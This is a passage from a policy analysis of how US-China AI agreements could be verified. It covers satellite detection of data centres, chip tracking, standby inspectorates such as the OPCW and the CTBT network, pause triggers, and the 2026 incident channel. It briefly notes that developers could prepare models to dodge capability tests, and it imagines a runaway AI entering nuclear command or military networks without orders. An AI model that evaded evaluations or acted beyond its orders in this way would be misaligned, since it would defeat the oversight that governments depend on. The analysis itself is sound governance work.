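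Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Training a single model across them would be harder than training it in one place, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical, and point out that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford a 30% higher cost. Together the sites would need about 120 megawatts, less than Horinger, and no single site would stand out.

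The problem grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.5-megawatt site three years from now could do the computing that takes a six-megawatt site today.

They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, starting at the fewer than 20 factories that can make advanced ones. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to ensure that none left. But this requires the country being watched to cooperate. Without that cooperation, outsiders can only compare estimates of chip sales with the sites they have found. By Epoch AI's figures, roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites missing from its database. Most of these are presumably ordinary data centres that nobody has studied yet, but a secret project using 1% of the world's chips could easily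 be among the missing sites.

Finding a site doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. Fans remove heat in the same way whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or helping to plan a military operation. Outsiders may not even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses those at another large Chinese site. Outsiders usually learn a site's purpose only if somebody tells them. Outlook Business cites a Bloomberg report that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, mainly to run models rather than train them. DeepSeek could later decide to use the chips mainly for training without altering the building.

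### Satellites that treaties protected

Governments did this kind of monitoring long before private companies could. Their national technical means include satellites that take sharper images than most commercial ones, and equipment for intercepting communications. They can learn things that outsiders can't, as the Pentagon may have done with the loaded silos. But a government may withhold its evidence to protect its sources, whereas anyone can check a public image.

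Arms control treaties gave national technical means a legal protection that commercial satellites never had. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment. The Soviet Union later complained about shelters that American crews had put over US missile silos, and the United States made the shelters smaller. China had made no such promise that would cover the domes at Yumen.

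The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START contained a similar ban on interference, which ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) says that satellites and other national means still monitor silos, submarines and bombers well, but that without inspections each side is losing track of how many warheads the other has deployed.

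### Decoys and mistakes

A state that knows how outsiders search can mislead them. Lewis and Eveleth quote an account that China, decades ago, dug shallow holes disguised as silos to protect its real missiles. The builders of a data centre could likewise add useless cooling units to make it look more powerful, or choose a design with no visible fans to make it look less powerful. Some of Amazon's ordinary data centres already have no obvious external cooling, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

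It is harder for a state to keep up a bluff through years of images, heat readings, permits and leaks than to hide, which only requires a site that nobody thinks to examine.

More monitors also make more mistakes. If each of the five groups has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a particular wind farm for a missile field, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. Waiting for two groups to find the same thing independently would cut this to about 2%, but also cut the chance of finding a real field from 83% to 47%. It is usually better for one group to publish the location and its reasons so that others can check that spot, though a government might react before they have finished.

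### When the images stop

Many independent analysts depend on the same few image suppliers, which in turn depend on governments. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 April that Planet would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the US government had asked all providers to do so. Vantor, another American company, had also restricted images of parts of the Middle East, but it told Gohd (*'It probably will start a precedent'*) that it wasn't responding to a specific government request.

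Planet had restored its supply by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in late November Washington again asked companies to limit images of the region. It feared that Iran could use them to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The fear is reasonable, but the restriction also keeps the public from checking what either side says about the war.

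*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* collected 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The *Post* found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. This count is a minimum because the journalists depended on what Iran published, which may have left out sites Iran preferred not to show.

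Sentinel-2 satellite images have pixels about ten metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not to count cooling fans. A monitor that wants both the US and Chinese governments to believe it should buy images from several countries, including some that neither government can instruct.

### How far monitoring can stand in for agreement

Outside monitoring can replace an agreement when a country only needs information about its rival. If American officials are about to start an expensive programme because they believe China has secretly overtaken them, a credible estimate that China's largest site is much smaller than theirs might stop them, and no Chinese official has to consent to the monitoring. A different estimate could start the race instead, as some members of Congress wanted after the silo discovery.

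Open-source monitoring can help prepare an agreement by giving negotiators a list of large sites to start from and showing them which limits outsiders could check, but it can't replace an agreement where each side wants the other to give something up. Outsiders could check a cap on the size of individual data centres fairly well. For a ban on training a certain kind of model, or the promise by Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military decisions, images can only supplement inspections and internal records.

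Suppose the two countries agreed to declare every AI site above 100 megawatts. An independent group that found an undeclared 200-megawatt site would give inspectors its address, and the host government would owe them an explanation. A site estimated at 110 megawatts would be much less useful as evidence, since the normal error in such estimates means its true power could be on either side of the limit.

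## Institutions and standby agreements prepared in advance

An independent group can find an undeclared data centre and tell inspectors where it is, but this helps only if somebody has already hired and trained the inspectors and settled where they may go. Governments can do much of this work before they agree to any limits. They can also write a *standby agreement*, which settles terms, staff or procedures in advance and takes effect when a stated condition is met. The condition might be a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or a test showing that a new model can help a beginner make a pathogen.

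### What can be ready before a crisis

| Source of delay | Work that governments can do early | Work left for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Draft the terms and have both sides' lawyers check them | Fill in the gaps and sign |
| Staff | Hire inspectors, train them and rehearse | Send them |
| Equipment | Buy it, test it and get security approval | Install it and check for tampering |
| Funding | Set money aside, with rules for releasing it | Release it |
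| Secure channels | Install them, decide who answers and test them | Use them |
| Political consent | Consult legislators and the rival's officials | Nearly all of it |

Leaders can promise in advance to act if a condition is met. Such a promise is easy to make when there is no crisis, and leaders can still refuse to act when the time comes.

Suppose an AI auditor already works well enough, and a serious cyberattack makes Washington and Beijing consider letting it check their missile records. Their leaders take two months to agree. Three jobs then run at the same time. Lawyers take six months to write the terms, inspectors train for 12 months, and the equipment takes 18 months to buy, test and approve. A four-month joint rehearsal follows.

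| Stage | Nothing prepared | Everything prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree | Months 0 to 2 | Months 0 to 2 |
| Legal text | Months 2 to 8 | Months 2 to 3, for updates |
| Staff | Months 2 to 14 | Months 2 to 3, for a refresher |
| Equipment | Months 2 to 20 | Months 2 to 3, for new checks |
| Joint rehearsal | Months 20 to 24 | Months 3 to 4 |
| First real audit | Month 24 | Month 4 |

Preparation saves 20 months here, but only if it covers the slowest job. If the governments had prepared the text and the staff but not the equipment, the first audit would still come in month 24. Preparation also can't replace the leaders' consent. If they took five years to agree, the first audit would come in month 62 with preparation and month 82 without it.

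Even an audit in month four comes too late to prevent the attack that caused the crisis. A standby agreement triggered by a disaster can only reduce the risk of the next one. To take effect before the first disaster, it needs an earlier trigger, such as a worrying test result.

### Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. Inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later, on 1 October. By the end of that month, Syria had wrecked the key equipment at all its declared production plants.

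This was possible mainly because the inspectorate already existed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had operated since 1997, and its inspectors had spent years watching the United States and Russia destroy their own stockpiles. They had equipment, laboratories and written procedures. Building such a body after the Ghouta attack would probably have taken governments years.

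The law was flexible too. The convention normally binds a new member 30 days after it joins, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally, which meant following its terms before they formally took effect. Inspectors could therefore start work about two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria on 14 October. The OPCW's members also had to write a special timetable, because the convention's ordinary deadlines were too slow. They adopted it on 27 September, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day.

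Provisional application can last far longer than intended. In January 1948 a group of countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally while they waited for a larger trade organisation. Governments never created that organisation, and the provisional rules shaped world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced them in 1995. Two governments could likewise start using an AI auditor provisionally while their legislatures considered a treaty, as long as their existing laws allowed it.

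The Syrian case is good evidence that a standing inspectorate can reduce years of delay to weeks. It does little to show that an inspectorate can get a country to consent, because Syria had refused to join the convention for two decades and agreed under the threat of American bombing and pressure from Russia, its main ally. Nobody could put the United States or China in that position. Syria's president could also join by decree, while an American president would usually need the Senate's approval.

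Syria cheated even though the process moved quickly. It shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after that. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote. An AI auditor that started work within weeks would be open to the same kind of deception if it read only the records its host chose to declare.

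### A test ban network without a test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty still isn't in force, but much of its monitoring system is running. The states that signed it in 1996 set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The treaty text listed the planned stations, so the commission could start work without further negotiation. Its members fund the work through yearly contributions.

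The International Monitoring System for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will have 337 facilities around the world if completed as planned, and about nine tenths of them are finished. Its stations use seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for low-frequency sound and detectors for radioactive particles. The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has announced. At the time of the first, in 2006, it was just over half built, but its seismometers recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site.

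However, the commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. It has rehearsed inspections, including in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but has never carried out a real one. Inspections matter for very small explosions, which distant sensors may miss. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia was probably not keeping its promise to stop testing. Russia denied it, and the network's data was not enough to settle the dispute.

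The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that rivals will pay for and host monitoring equipment for decades, even though the treaty has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but kept its stations running. Participation can still be slow. The treaty's preparatory commission didn't certify its first station in China until 2016, 20 years after China signed.

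The network has weakened one of the main arguments that American senators made against the treaty in 1999, that nobody could check compliance. The treaty is still not in force, and the remaining holdouts have other reasons for staying out. India and Pakistan worry about each other, and some American politicians want to keep the option of testing.

The sensors have survived partly because they have other uses. They help with tsunami warnings, and in 2011 they tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear accident. Equipment for checking AI agreements might keep its funding more easily if data centre operators also used it every day, for example to detect intruders.

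### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, people inside the leading AI companies called for this kind of preparation. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies building advanced AI had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" when it came out on 28 July. The AI commentator thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement's only request is that the US government back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

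The statement responds to the worry that AI may soon do most AI research, so that models improve faster than people can understand or control them. It says that industry and governments may then need to slow down to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone.

The AI workers who signed the statement want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone does, but their statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause".

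*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day the total had reached 1,224, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. thezvi points out that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

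These numbers are impressive for such fierce competitors, but they come to about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and at most 2% of Google DeepMind's. All but 18 of the original signatories worked for four American companies, so the list gives almost no evidence of what Chinese developers would accept. The statement also names no threshold, deadline or institution, which made it easier to sign but leaves open whether the same people would support a specific rule that stopped their own company's next model.

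The request is mainly for tools to verify AI systems, rather than for AI that checks compliance with treaties. But both need some of the same resources, including secure buildings, trusted computers and trained inspectors, so funding one would help the other.

Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, thinks the statement plays down the danger. He praises its admission that society may need to buy time, but doubts that better security and oversight could restrain AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, tools for a moderate slowdown could be too weak even if they were ready on time.

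In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Companies can also act alone in an emergency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

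### Agreements with a trigger

Several proposals specify what would trigger a slowdown. An early one, *Coordinated Pausing*, relies on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They all resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. Developers could do this voluntarily, sign contracts with one another, share an auditor that enforces the pause, or follow a legal requirement.

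The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would apply similar logic to states. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing to train a model would come under strict oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the developers' models, security and decision-making, and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

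MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ computing operations from the start and monitor training above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times the higher limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s would have to be kept in a monitored building. The limits would stay until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. The draft's supporters admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that it carries some risk of helping authoritarian governments.

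| Proposal | What starts the restriction | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | Developers pause related work until they have safeguards |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits find an unacceptable risk in a large model | Safety institutes can order a pause |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty enters into force | Limits last until superintelligence can be built safely |

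Governments could sign the first two while giving up less at the start, because nothing stops until somebody finds a danger. MIRI's version requires them to give up much more at the start, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger in time.

Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND paper that proposes five lines of effort for contingency planning by the US government. The RAND paper's premise is that keeping future cooperation with China possible serves American interests. The US could start on such a plan without waiting for China, but the plan couldn't oblige either country to act in a crisis.

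### Who decides that the condition has come true

People often agree on a trigger but disagree when they have to apply it. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development after detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Most of the possible disagreement is about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, which that wording leaves open.

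*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises about the arrival of "AGI", roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A treaty triggered by "the development of AGI" would have led to an argument about what AGI means.

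Computing is easier to measure than ability, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Ability tests track the danger more closely, but a developer that fears a pause can avoid them or prepare its model for them.

The choice of judges matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each examine a model. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous, and their errors are independent. If either institute can start a pause, they will catch 96% of dangerous models but also stop 19% of safe ones. If both must agree, they will stop only 1% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones.

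Governments could also abuse either rule, by blocking every pause or by raising false alarms, as they could with a pair of AI auditors supplied by rival states. A graduated response would lower the stakes. For example, one institute's finding could trigger a short pause and a joint examination, while a longer pause would require both institutes to agree.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

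The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is the closest thing they have to a standby arrangement for AI. They need one for emergencies like the one described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In that article, American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

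Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The two sides kept their dispute over chip exports out of that discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 September, as the presidents finished their summit in Washington, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it looked as if the summit would produce no formal agreement on AI.

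Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the channel and the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Wu reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

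On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

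Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*; Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China shortly before the meeting.

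It is less clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced which incidents warrant using the channel or who answers it. They may have settled these points in private, since publishing a useful threshold could reveal what each side can detect. But a junior official who discovers a runaway AI system at night needs to know whether to report it, and won't know if the rule is shared only with a few senior people.

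Older agreements show what a finished standby agreement might contain. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres to exchange notifications, and staff kept these open day and night. A comparable rule for AI might require each government to alert the other whenever it learns that an AI system has entered the other's military or power networks without orders.

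A working hotline doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Kelly and colleagues therefore want the two sides to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Monthly tests of the hotline would also show whether each side answers.

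The United States and China have not yet agreed on the purpose of their AI dialogue. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would probably limit Chinese AI and modestly limit American AI. Brookings objects that this would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. It also discusses an alternative from the analyst Paul Triolo, a mechanism for managing crises with agreed red lines. This could start sooner because neither country would have to give up a capability, but it would do less to prevent a crisis. On 23 November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) still treated how the two governments would take the dialogue and channel forward as an open question.

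### Decay, capture and the wrong tools

Institutions prepared in advance can lose their capacity before they are needed. If 15% of an inspectorate's trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 44% remain after five years. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty lasted almost six more years. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a wider weakening of the arrangements for managing nuclear risks as those risks have grown. The OPCW stayed ready for Syria because it had inspections to do every week. An AI inspectorate could similarly keep its skills by checking low-stakes agreements or running exercises with invented incidents.

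Companies could capture an institution that depends on them for expertise. OpenAI has said it hopes to help build the pacing tools, and it will know much more than most officials about how its models work. But it would also gain from a threshold that applied to its competitors' models and not to its own next one. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for the work themselves, hiring outside testers and publishing the reasons for each threshold, but they can't eliminate it while most of the best engineers work for the companies.

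Institutions prepared in advance may also address the wrong problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping, the usual methods of arms control, don't suit AI because it is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons. It adds that slowing everyone else down would help China, which it says is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. The first objection is stronger against a cap on all AI than against a tool for checking missile records, since the items being counted there are still weapons. The second depends on how closely inspectors could check that China slowed down too.

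The OPCW had a milder form of this problem in Syria. Its inspectors were ready to verify the destruction of declared weapons, but Syria could legally own chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. The organisation could confirm that someone had used chlorine in an attack, but its members didn't give it general authority to identify the attackers until 2018. Equipment that counts AI chips would likewise be useless for checking that officers make the final decision in a strike. Governments that can't predict the next agreement should therefore begin with what many agreements would need, such as secure buildings, trained inspectors and a common definition of an incident.

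Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. A government that funds a study of how to slow down can claim to be dealing with the danger while its companies race ahead. Even sincere preparation can look like stalling to a rival. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would speed up verification technology and keep cooperation possible, but would also extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Chinese officials may wonder whether the United States plans to use the verification tools or only to negotiate from further ahead. Public deadlines would help, as would an early joint trial in which the United States also had to accept inspections.

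The force of this objection depends on what a government could do instead. Nobody has an AI auditor that Washington and Beijing could both trust with military secrets, so preparing for one postpones very little. That doesn't justify waiting for a standby agreement before patching hospital software, screening DNA orders or testing models before release, since these measures don't need a rival's consent or a new institution.
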